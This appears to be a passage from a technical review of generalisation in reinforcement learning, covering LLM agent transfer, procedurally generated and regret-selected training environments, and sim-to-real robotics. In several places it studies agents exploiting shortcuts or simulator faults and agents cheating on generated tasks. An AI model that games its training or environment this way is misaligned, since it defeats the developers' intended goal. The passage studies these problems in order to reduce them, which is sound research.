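| Training environment | Gain there, in points | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
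| ALFWorld | +60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | +20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All 12 results outside the training environments were lower after training than before. The average drop ranged from 2.2 points after SciWorld training to 6.7 points after ALFWorld training. Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, lowered SciWorld results less than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld, like SciWorld, has the agent handle everyday objects.

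The researchers chose two properties that might explain this ranking. State information richness is the amount of information the agent has to read, which they measured by the average number of characters in an observation. Planning complexity is the difficulty of composing a long plan. They measured it by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

| Environment | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
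|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 |

SciWorld and Sokoban score fairly high on both measures, while WebShop requires less planning and ALFWorld has shorter observations.

### How much four environments can support

The researchers call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive", and their caution is justified because four environments can be ranked in only 24 ways. A property unrelated to transfer would match any given ranking one time in 24, and someone who considered a dozen independent properties would have about a 40% chance of finding an exact match. Neither of the two chosen properties matches the ranking exactly by itself, and combining two properties makes it easier to fit four cases.

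The planning measure also depends heavily on how often the starting model fails. It ranks the environments from Sokoban down to WebShop, the reverse of their ranking by starting success rate. Given those success rates, the averages imply that a successful attempt took about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 in ALFWorld. Sokoban may rank highest because the model usually failed at it, rather than because its solutions are long.

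Another possible explanation is that a larger gain in training causes more damage elsewhere. To test this, the researchers trained the model in Sokoban for twice as long, which raised its gain there to more than 66 points. It still scored higher in WebShop than the model trained in the more realistic ALFWorld environment (36.9% against 30.5%). But its SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% after ALFWorld training, so Sokoban's advantage there disappeared once the gains in training were similar.

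An intervention gives stronger evidence than the ranking. The researchers added irrelevant details to the observations in half the training attempts, without changing the task or the reward. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that a wall was blue or that a monitor showed a shopping page. In 15 comparisons across both starting models, the added details raised the score outside the training environment 11 times, lowered it three times and left it unchanged once. The average improvement was 2.8 points. The SFT-prepared model gained most in ALFWorld after WebShop training, where its success rate rose from 17.0% to 25.8%.

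In 14 of the 15 cases, the agent still scored below its starting model, so the additions mainly reduced the damage. The experiment shows that irrelevant details can help an agent, but because the random details made observations both longer and more varied, it does not separate the effect of more information from the effect of more variety.

### Written reasoning and preparation

In the main experiments, the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* also describes runs in which it gave only the action. Omitting the reasoning raised the SFT-prepared model's gain in Sokoban from 35.7 to 60.7 points, but its success rates in the other environments were lower than with reasoning: 9.2% against 20.0% in ALFWorld, 25.8% against 34.0% in WebShop and 7.8% against 13.0% in SciWorld.

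The gap was largest after ALFWorld training, where the agent succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with reasoning and 1.0% without. The researchers think that written reasoning makes an agent less likely to rely on shortcuts that work only in training. However, they give only one set of starting scores for both conditions, so some of the drop may come from answering without reasoning at test time, which could lower even an untrained model's score. But agents trained in WebShop or SciWorld did better in Sokoban without reasoning when they started from the SFT-prepared model.

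Preparing the model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) protected its performance in the environments that the SFT covered. After Sokoban training, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without this preparation, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. The WebShop examples used for SFT were the model's own attempts, including failures, so the protection did not require expert demonstrations.

The same preparation made the model more likely to lose skills that the SFT data didn't cover. After WebShop training, the success rate on Sokoban, which was not in the SFT data, fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the model with the preparation but barely changed in the model without it, going from 12.5% to 12.8%. A developer who knows where people will use an agent can include those settings in the SFT data, but otherwise narrow preparation may damage skills that users turn out to need.

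### Customer support, office work and coding

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report gains on every outside benchmark they list in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a fictional seller of computer parts. The agent had 23 tools for jobs such as looking up orders and processing returns. Another language model graded each answer against criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

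The agent met every criterion on 36.8% of new tasks, up from 25.4%. Its scores also rose by 4.5 points on a test of calling several functions at once, 7.4 points on a retail customer-service test and 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a set of long tasks involving 32 software applications.

Mehta and colleagues all work for Surge AI, which built the environment and supplies training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in the result. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the scores wrong. They suggest that the environment's quality, diversity and realism helped the skills transfer, but they did not train the same model in a less realistic environment, so the experiment cannot show that realism mattered. The three outside tests also resemble the training, since all of them involve calling software tools and one is about retail customer service.

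A later experiment from the same company tested transfer between less similar tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The training set contained no software-engineering tasks, yet the model improved on SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to fix problems in real code repositories. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), from the same group, reports that its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The model also gained between 2.8 and 9.6 points on four other outside benchmarks.

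In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) attribute this transfer to four working habits: choosing a goal for the next stretch of work, gathering the information needed, keeping the larger objective in view and checking that the work is complete. They compared records of the model's work before and after training and found that all four habits improved, in both office tasks and code. This fits their explanation but does not show that the habits caused the higher scores.

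The reported gain also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples came from a teacher model, so the student may have picked up useful habits from it before reinforcement learning began. Mehta and colleagues kept the tasks and graders from external tests out of training, but they used Toolathlon scores to choose the model family and the teacher. The 9.6-point gain on Toolathlon is therefore not fully independent of those choices, though this objection does not apply directly to the coding result.

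The office tasks may also require some of the same skills as coding. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Agentic RL*, a blog post about the experiment, lists terminal operations and file systems among the task categories. An agent can practise finding and editing files in an office task and then do the same in a code repository.

### Learning to predict what an environment will do

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to take the place of an agent's environment. The model predicts the environment's response from the session history and the agent's latest command. Another language model scores the prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality.

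In one experiment, researchers applied reinforcement learning only to a language model's predictions of terminal output. Its score on these predictions rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its prediction scores also rose in three areas this training did not cover: from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for calls to outside tools.

The team takes this as evidence that the model learned general facts about how environments respond to actions. But the gains began within the first 10 training steps, which is very little time to learn such facts, so some of the improvement may instead come from learning how to present a prediction. The result also covers only how well the model predicts, not how well it acts.

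In a separate experiment, the team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses in several kinds of environment, then tested how well it acted in tasks that required many steps and real tool calls. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 42.2 to 47.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, a test of function calling. The team describes function calling as absent from the training, but one of the seven prediction domains covers responses to tool calls in a structured format, so BFCL v4 is not entirely unfamiliar.

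Better prediction probably explains part of the gain. The model's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench sometimes included a prediction of what a command would do, and training raised the share of correct predictions from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the delivery route would not help, because the server checks whether a recipient exists before it looks up the route. The untrained model got this order wrong and ran out of time.

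The team also used its finished predictor as a training environment for a search agent. The predictor generated fictional worlds, such as one in which 430 people had moved to Mars, so the agent could not answer from memory. The predictor was also instructed to leave complete answers out of the search summaries, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

After this training, the agent's score on WideSearch, which requires collecting facts from the real web, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine for a similar time reached 45.6. The live engine's summaries often contained enough information, so the agent trained with it learned to open fewer pages, going from about 2.5 per task to 1.5. The agent trained in the invented worlds came to open 4.0. Finding the invented facts required more of the skill that the test measured.

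In a related experiment with software tools, an agent's score on Toolathlon fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, after training in an ordinary simulation. When the team added obstacles such as intermittent errors and incomplete results, the score rose to 36.1.

### Why the studies disagree

Xi and colleagues and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* both use WebShop and ALFWorld, so their results there can be compared directly. The two groups ran and scored the environments differently, though, so whether a score rose or fell is more informative than the score itself.

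| Starting model | WebShop, before and after ALFWorld training | ALFWorld, before and after WebShop training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Llama-3.1, after 20 steps in WebShop | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1, after SFT | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The same pair of environments can produce a gain or a loss depending on the model, probably in part because of how the model acquired its earlier skill. Qwen could already complete some WebShop tasks before the experiment, while Llama had learned to do so in just 20 training steps. A skill learned so recently may be easier to lose, and the protective effect of SFT supports this explanation.

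The baseline also affects how much a model can gain. Almost any practice as an agent could correct an untrained model's clumsy searches or badly formed commands, and that would count as positive transfer. The Meta researchers had already given their models some of this practice, which left less room for easy improvement.

Similar interfaces help explain the company results. Many of the companies' training tasks and outside tests use structured calls to software tools, so an agent that learns to read tool descriptions and check results can reuse those skills directly. Xi and colleagues' environments have their own commands and ways of reporting errors, and the largest gain in their study occurred between two environments that both require searching.

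The company models are also much larger than those in the two academic-style comparisons, with 35 to 357 billion parameters against 3 to 8 billion. They may have more general skill for training to bring out. But the training tasks, algorithms and tests also differ, so these results cannot isolate the effect of size. An experiment could separate the effect of size from that of the training method by training a small and a large model from the same family on the office tasks, and testing each after SFT and again after reinforcement learning.

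## Increasing the variety of training environments

A developer who cannot predict where people will use an agent can train it in many different environments. Variety helps when it makes shortcuts fail. In the corridor example, placing the lights at random defeats "go to the brighter end", moving the door defeats "go away from the door", and moving the station defeats "go east". A network could still store the failures as exceptions, but each new batch of corridors would require more exceptions. Eventually, learning to look for the station should be easier. This is an assumption about how networks learn, but it fits the Procgen results, where training on enough levels closed the gap between training and test scores.

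Adding variety does not help if the agent can still use the same shortcut, as when the wall colours change but the station never moves. But it is hard to predict which kinds of variety will help, because an agent can base a shortcut on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as the background colour in the Explore-Go grid. The irrelevant details that the Meta researchers added to observations probably helped for a similar reason.

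### A generator of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a DeepMind generator that is much more varied than Procgen. An XLand task combines a simulated 3D world, a game and sometimes other players. The game gives each player a goal made of simple relations, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "be near the yellow cube", joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, who tries to stay out of sight. Each game lasts 900 steps, and a player earns 1 point for every step on which its goal is met. The agent receives its goal as an input but has to work out from what it sees whether the goal is met.

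Most random tasks are too hard or too easy to teach an agent anything. Before using a task for training, the system had the agent and a program that acts at random play it ten times each. It kept the task only if the agent seldom scored very highly and usually beat the random program by some margin, and the random program scored poorly. The system adjusted these thresholds during training by running several agents side by side with different thresholds and copying the settings of those that did better across the whole range of tasks. Without this filtering, the score that the agent exceeded on 90% of games fell by about 65%, so a large supply of varied tasks was not enough.

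The researchers held out 1,678 combinations of world and game and paired each with seven kinds of co-player, making 11,746 test tasks. They also designed 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. This is an easy standard to meet, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. On the hand-designed tasks, the agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible result.

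In one of these tests, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor without a ramp, a situation that the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have been throwing objects because it generally does so when it doesn't know what to do, rather than to search for a ramp.

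All these tests took place inside XLand, with the same controls and physics, and with objects in four shapes and three colours. They show that skills transferred to new games, but a policy could depend on any feature that all XLand games share and still pass.

### Skills that transfer and the ability to adapt

An agent can succeed on a new task because it already has the right skill, or because it learns what to do during the task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA to learn during the task. They added rules to XLand that make some objects vanish and others appear when, for example, a yellow sphere comes near a black cube. In many tasks, they hid some or all of these rules from the agent.

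Suppose an agent has three objects, and only one of the three possible pairs combines to produce the object it needs. If it combines a wrong pair, both objects disappear until the next attempt. An agent without memory succeeds a third of the time on average, however often it tries. An agent that remembers its failures and successes succeeds with probability 1/3 on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second and 1 on the third. It can do this without knowing the rule in advance if it knows how to experiment.

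To train this ability, the team divided each episode into one to six trials of the same task. The simulator reset the world after each trial, but AdA kept its memory until the episode ended. The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, so memorising the rules of particular tasks would have helped little. Experimenting and remembering the results worked on a large share of the tasks.

AdA's score on its first trial measures how well its skills transfer, and its improvement over later trials measures adaptation. Its network weights stayed fixed, but it improved with more trials on over 80% of held-out tasks. Its first-trial performance matched that of an agent trained only on single-trial episodes, so learning to adapt did not weaken the skills it started with. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over successive trials about as fast as human players did, though the players reported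 lag, which may have lowered their scores. People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare among the tasks XLand generates.

The team also compared pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, most clearly on those where scores were lowest. The larger of two networks benefited more. Two pool sizes are too few to show how quickly the benefit of extra tasks declines. The larger pool also contained 12.5 times as many worlds and ten times as many games, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new layouts from that of new rules.

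Kirk and colleagues make a related objection to environments that rely entirely on procedural generation. A new random seed may change the layout, the colours and the opponents together, so researchers cannot tell which change made an agent fail. They recommend combining random generation with factors that researchers can set individually.

Such training also requires a lot of simulated play. AdA's main single-agent run lasted 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second.

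### Choosing levels by regret

The best method for selecting AdA's training tasks favoured those with high estimated regret. Regret is the best return achievable on a task minus the agent's return.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed training a program to design levels with high regret. A human designer decides which settings can vary, such as the positions of walls, and the program chooses their values. Some invented figures for three mazes show why regret is useful:

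| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has mastered it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| It has no route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It has a route, but the agent gets lost | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

A program that only minimised the agent's return would choose the impossible maze, where the agent would learn nothing. A program that maximises regret chooses the third maze. If faster solutions earn more reward, it also tends to choose the easiest maze the agent cannot yet solve, because the best achievable return is higher there. As the agent improves, the program has to find harder mazes.

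The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent, called the antagonist, on the same levels. Each agent attempts a level several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the first agent's average return. The level designer and the antagonist are trained to increase this difference, while the first agent is trained to reduce it.

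The researchers tested agents on complex mazes they designed by hand. PAIRED agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a designer that minimised their return succeeded in 10% and 0% of attempts, and those trained on random layouts solved neither maze. These percentages come from 50 attempts per maze.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist cannot do better by changing their strategies together, the first agent has the lowest possible worst-case regret. But training may never reach that equilibrium. PAIRED's estimate of regret can also miss a weakness that both agents share. If both agents always go east, PAIRED estimates zero regret for a corridor with the station in the west, although the true regret is about 1. The designer is then not rewarded for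 building such corridors. Self-play in Go had a similar problem, because KataGo's opponent had the same weaknesses as KataGo.

### Cheaper estimates and their failures

Later methods often do without the second agent. Prioritised level replay generates random levels, scores them with an easily computed substitute for regret and stores the highest-scoring ones for further training. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small random edits to stored levels. One common substitute for regret compares the best return the agent has achieved on a level with its current estimate of the return.

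Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two of these substitutes on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator. Neither reliably identified the levels that the agent could solve only sometimes, and both often gave high scores to levels it had already mastered. The researchers instead ranked levels by "learnability", defined as

p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. GRPO also learns nothing at those two extremes. Training on levels with high learnability outperformed random sampling, prioritised level replay and ACCEL in four sets of environments.

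Learnability is also zero for solvable levels that the robot always fails. If the robot always goes east, for example, a corridor with the station in the west gets the same score as an impossible level, even though its regret is high. Rutherford and colleagues' method draws half of its training levels at random by default, so the robot would still see some of these corridors if the generator made them, but the ranking would not make them more frequent.

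Even when regret is measured exactly, it can direct training to the wrong levels. Suppose the robot must choose an end of the corridor before it can see the station. It will sometimes choose wrong, while the best policy for that particular corridor always goes the right way, so no amount of training removes this regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that the level designer can end up choosing only levels like this, and learning then stops even though the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refinement that continues training on those other levels.

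### Rare levels that expose a shortcut

Regret is most useful when a generator only occasionally produces a level on which a shortcut fails. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top-left corner, so the mouse could earn nearly full reward by always running there.

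If a share α of mazes have the cheese outside the corner, and returns lie between 0 and 1, always running to the corner lowers the average return by at most α. Training that stops once the policy is within ε of the best average return can therefore stop at this shortcut whenever α is no larger than ε. At α = 1%, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.01. A designer that maximises regret would present only mazes where the shortcut fails, which could raise the shortfall to nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent sees the whole level, a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels.

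In the experiments, the mouse trained with random sampling learned to look for the cheese only when at least about 10% of mazes had it away from the corner. With the regret-based methods, 1% or less was enough. However, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in a harder game, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. ACCEL estimated the best achievable return from the agent's highest return so far. This estimate was probably too low on the rare levels, because the agent seldom did well there by chance. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, ACCEL worked at every proportion of rare levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

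If the generator never produces a level that exposes the shortcut, replaying its levels cannot help. ACCEL can still succeed if its edits can move the cheese, but a designer must have allowed such edits. The method also needs a correct reward on the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have checked.

### Environments generated for language models

Language models can now write environments as well as train in them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several systems that do this. Scale-SWE divides the work of making a programming task among three agents, which build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. CLI-Gym has agents break working computer set-ups to produce repair tasks. AgentScaler uses 30,000 software interfaces from existing datasets to build its environments. *Agent-World* (2026) collects databases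 about real-world topics from the web, then generates tools and checkable tasks for each database.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether training on such tasks transfers. It took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning using only generated agent tasks. The tasks were hard. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12% of the time and the best competing model 62%. After training, the model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use, Tau2Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe.

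This is evidence of transfer beyond the generated tasks, although the developer made the measurement itself. The experiment compares training on generated tasks with no such training, so it does not show how much the number of environments mattered. Measuring held-out performance at several numbers of environments would help, particularly if the total amount of training stayed fixed. Otherwise a larger collection might do better only because the model trained for longer.

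A large set of environments can also be less varied than its size suggests. Agent-World sorts its environments under more than 2,000 detailed labels. An agent that moves from a database of hotels to one of museums encounters new facts, but the tools may return errors in the same way and the tasks may follow the same pattern. A shortcut based on those shared features would work in both. Testing the agent on environments from a different generator would be more likely to reveal the shortcut.

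Training on more environments can also cause interference, where training on one task makes the model worse at another. Luo and colleagues distinguish this from synergy, where skills learned on one task help with another. Xi and colleagues found little sign of interference when they mixed five environments, but that is weak evidence about collections of hundreds. An average score could also hide interference, because large gains in some environments can outweigh losses in others.

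Generated tasks can also be faulty, and nobody can inspect thousands of them by hand. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an automated check. One agent builds the environment, tests it and removes any traces of the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an inspecting agent reviews their work for factual errors, tests that do not match the instructions and ways to cheat. A repair agent then fixes the faults and submits the task for another check. If the same model does all these jobs, the inspector may overlook the same mistakes as the builder.

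DeepSeek also collects cases where its models failed its employees and turns them into training environments. This resembles selecting levels by regret, because people often report a failure when they believe the task was possible. Employees can also report problems that nobody thought to include in the generator, whereas a regret-based designer can vary only the settings it has been given.

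## Robots trained in inaccurate simulators

Researchers train robots in simulators because real practice is slow and breaks the hardware. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a set-up at OpenAI that produced about two years of simulated practice per hour. But a thousand simulated warehouses may all contain the same mistake about how wheels grip the floor. Roboticists call the difference between the simulator and the world the reality gap.

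### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value, its expected discounted return, can differ between two environments with the same states and actions. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's expected reward in any state, and ε_T the largest L1 error in its transitions. The L1 error is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the simulated and the true probability. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original lemma as

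|V_world − V_sim| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The proof follows a single step. Call the largest difference in value from any state D. The reward on this step differs by at most ε_R. An L1 error of ε_T puts a share ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and being in a wrong state can change the rest of the return by at most 1/(1 − γ). Any difference that remains after that is again at most D. The last two terms lie one step ahead, so they carry a factor of γ:

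D ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

Solving for D gives the lemma. With γ = 0.99, correct rewards and ε_T = 0.01, the bound is 49.5, and the highest possible value is 100. With correct transitions and a reward error of 0.01, the bound is only 1. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma with the same constant.

This version overcounts. It charges for another 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 100% after 200 steps, although at least 37% of the probability must still agree by then. Lobel and Parr track the agreement directly. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which leads to the bound

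1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same numbers, this bound is 33.1. Nobody can lower it without extra assumptions, because one simple case reaches it exactly. In that case, a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its value is 100. In the real world it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up, so its value is 66.9, which is 33.1 lower. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers fit the simulator, and proposes a minimax objective, which targets the worst case.

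The lemma explains how errors compound, but it rarely gives a useful guarantee for a physical robot. If a simulator predicts one exact fingertip position and is wrong by a tenth of a millimetre, it puts all its probability on the wrong state. The L1 error is 2, the maximum, and even the tight bound allows a difference of 99. Yet a robot that measures its fingertips again a moment later may lose almost no performance.

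### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a developer picks the policy that scores best in the simulator. The policy that is really best may score too low there, and the one the developer picks may score too high, so Lobel and Parr's limit on the loss is twice the bound for a single policy. In the example, that limit is 66 points, or 99 with the original lemma.

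Suppose a fault in the warehouse simulator lets the robot drive through the corner of a shelf at one of 10,000 floor positions. The shortcut delivers a parcel in 20 steps for a return of 0.80, while the route around the shelf takes 60 steps and returns 0.40. Training will favour the shortcut. In the real building, the robot pushes against the shelf until the episode ends after 100 steps, for a return of −1.00. The opposite error, such as a simulated wall across an aisle that is actually open, would only lengthen the robot's route.

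This simulator's L1 error is 2 at the faulty position and zero elsewhere, which averages 0.0002 over the whole floor. But over the 20 positions on the trained robot's route, it averages 0.1, which is 500 times as much. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. (Its constant is twice as large as in Lobel and Parr's version.) Training changes which states the policy visits, so a simulator that was accurate for an untrained robot can be badly wrong for a trained one.

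Even random errors in a simulator can make the top-scoring policy look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would all earn 60 in the real world, and the simulator scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 5. The best simulated score will be about 76, and the extra 16 points are entirely due to error.

### Measuring the robot and correcting the simulator

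The obvious way to correct an inaccurate simulator is to measure the real system and adjust the simulator to match. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues sent the same commands to OpenAI's robot hand and its simulated copy, and found that the joints moved to visibly different positions. In the real fingers, as in human ones, the segment nearer the palm bends before the fingertip does, but in the simulator both joints moved by roughly the same amount. The team added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger except the thumb, then adjusted the settings until the simulated movements matched the recorded ones as closely as possible. They report that this significantly improved performance.

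Developers can also withhold information that the simulator cannot reproduce. Andrychowicz and colleagues left the hand's touch sensors out of the policy's observations because the sensors' readings varied with air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich trained a policy for the drone-racing system Swift in simulation, then recorded real flights. They used the recordings to model the remaining errors in the drone's predicted motion and in its estimates of its own position, added these error models to the simulator, and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The races tested only the full system, so they do not show how much the corrections contributed.

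### Randomising what nobody can measure

Even after calibration, the 2018 simulator was crude. It turned the hand's joints directly, whereas the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated all contact as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore used domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied physical properties by random factors, ranging from 0.7 to 1.3 for friction, 0.5 to 1.5 for masses and 0.3 to 3 for joint damping. To imitate effects it did not properly model, it also delayed commands, added slack to the motors, gave the object small random pushes and briefly froze tracking markers.

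The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 successes. The researchers trained five policies with different parts of the randomisation removed and tested each in ten trials on the real hand.

| Training | Mean successes | Median successes |
|---|---|---|
| All randomisation | 18.8 | 13 |
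| No noise in the observations | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No variation in the physics | 3.5 | 2 |
| No imitation of unmodelled effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomisation | 1.1 | 0 |

The policy in the first row had a median of 50 in simulation, so most of the reality gap remained. Its ten real trials ranged from 1 to 50 successes, too wide a spread to show whether observation noise helped. The physics and the unmodelled effects clearly mattered, since leaving out either one lost most of the benefit. Randomisation also lengthened training, from about 3 years of simulated practice with nothing varied to about 100 years with everything varied.

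Randomizing simulated images also helps networks trained on them work with real ones. Akkaya and colleagues trained a network to estimate a Rubik's cube's orientation from simulated images. Without random variation in lighting, colours and other visual features, its average error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With this variation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

A person has to choose the ranges over which the simulator's settings vary, and ranges that once worked well can stop working. When Akkaya and colleagues put the 2018 policy back on the hand a year later, after changes to the hardware, its median number of consecutive successes fell from 13 to 2. They developed automatic domain randomisation, which starts from a single simulated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves.

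| Policy | Mean in simulation | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, tested in 2018 | 43.4 | 13 |
| Same policy, tested in 2019 | 33.8 | 2 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 1 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, months of training | 46.7 | 42 |

The third and fourth policies differ only in the range of environments they trained on. The third scored slightly higher in simulation but failed almost completely on the physical hand, so a developer choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong one. The last policy trained at a larger scale and its network changed during training, so its lead is not due only to the wider range of environments.

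The Rubik's cube was harder. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand carried out the moves. A full scramble took 43 successful turns and flips. The best policy completed half a scramble in six of ten trials and a full one in two, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, it completed half a scramble in two trials and never a full one. At equal training time, automatic ranges barely beat hand-chosen ones on this task, with medians of 3 and 2 successful turns and flips, and neither policy ever completed half a scramble, so the months of extra training were essential to the best policy's results.

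### Working out the physics while acting

OpenAI's policies used an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from step to step. A policy with this kind of memory can infer what kind of block it is holding and adjust, while a policy without memory has to apply the same rule at every simulated friction value. Similarly, a good policy under Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP infers which environment it is in.

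Andrychowicz and colleagues found that, after the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, they could tell from its memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. On the real hand, the policy with memory had a median of 13 successes, while versions without it had medians of 3 and 3.5. These trials took place at different times, which seriously weakens the comparison because the 2018 policy later performed much worse on altered hardware. Stronger evidence comes from the simulator, where memory made no difference to final performance when the physics was fixed but helped when it varied.

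Akkaya and colleagues tested the explanation by disrupting simulated trials partway through. The hand's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped the policy's memory, the flips slowed down again and then recovered. Suddenly changing the physics had a similar effect and also made the hand drop the cube more often. After they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never did as well as it did with every joint working.

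Akkaya and colleagues could predict the Rubik's cube's size from the policy's memory with over 80% accuracy, but they could predict the cube's mass with only 50% to 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They suggest that mass matters less for turning the faces.

### Training with a better-informed teacher

Randomised physics and noisy sensors make learning from reward much harder, so teacher-student training splits training into two stages. A teacher policy first learns from reward in the simulator, using information that no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground and the friction under each foot. A student policy, which receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, then learns to copy the teacher's actions.

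In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), the student network for a four-legged robot learned to walk by copying a teacher, but the same network never learned to balance when trained directly on the reward. One likely reason is that a robot that falls at once gets little useful feedback from its reward, whereas a teacher provides a target for every movement.

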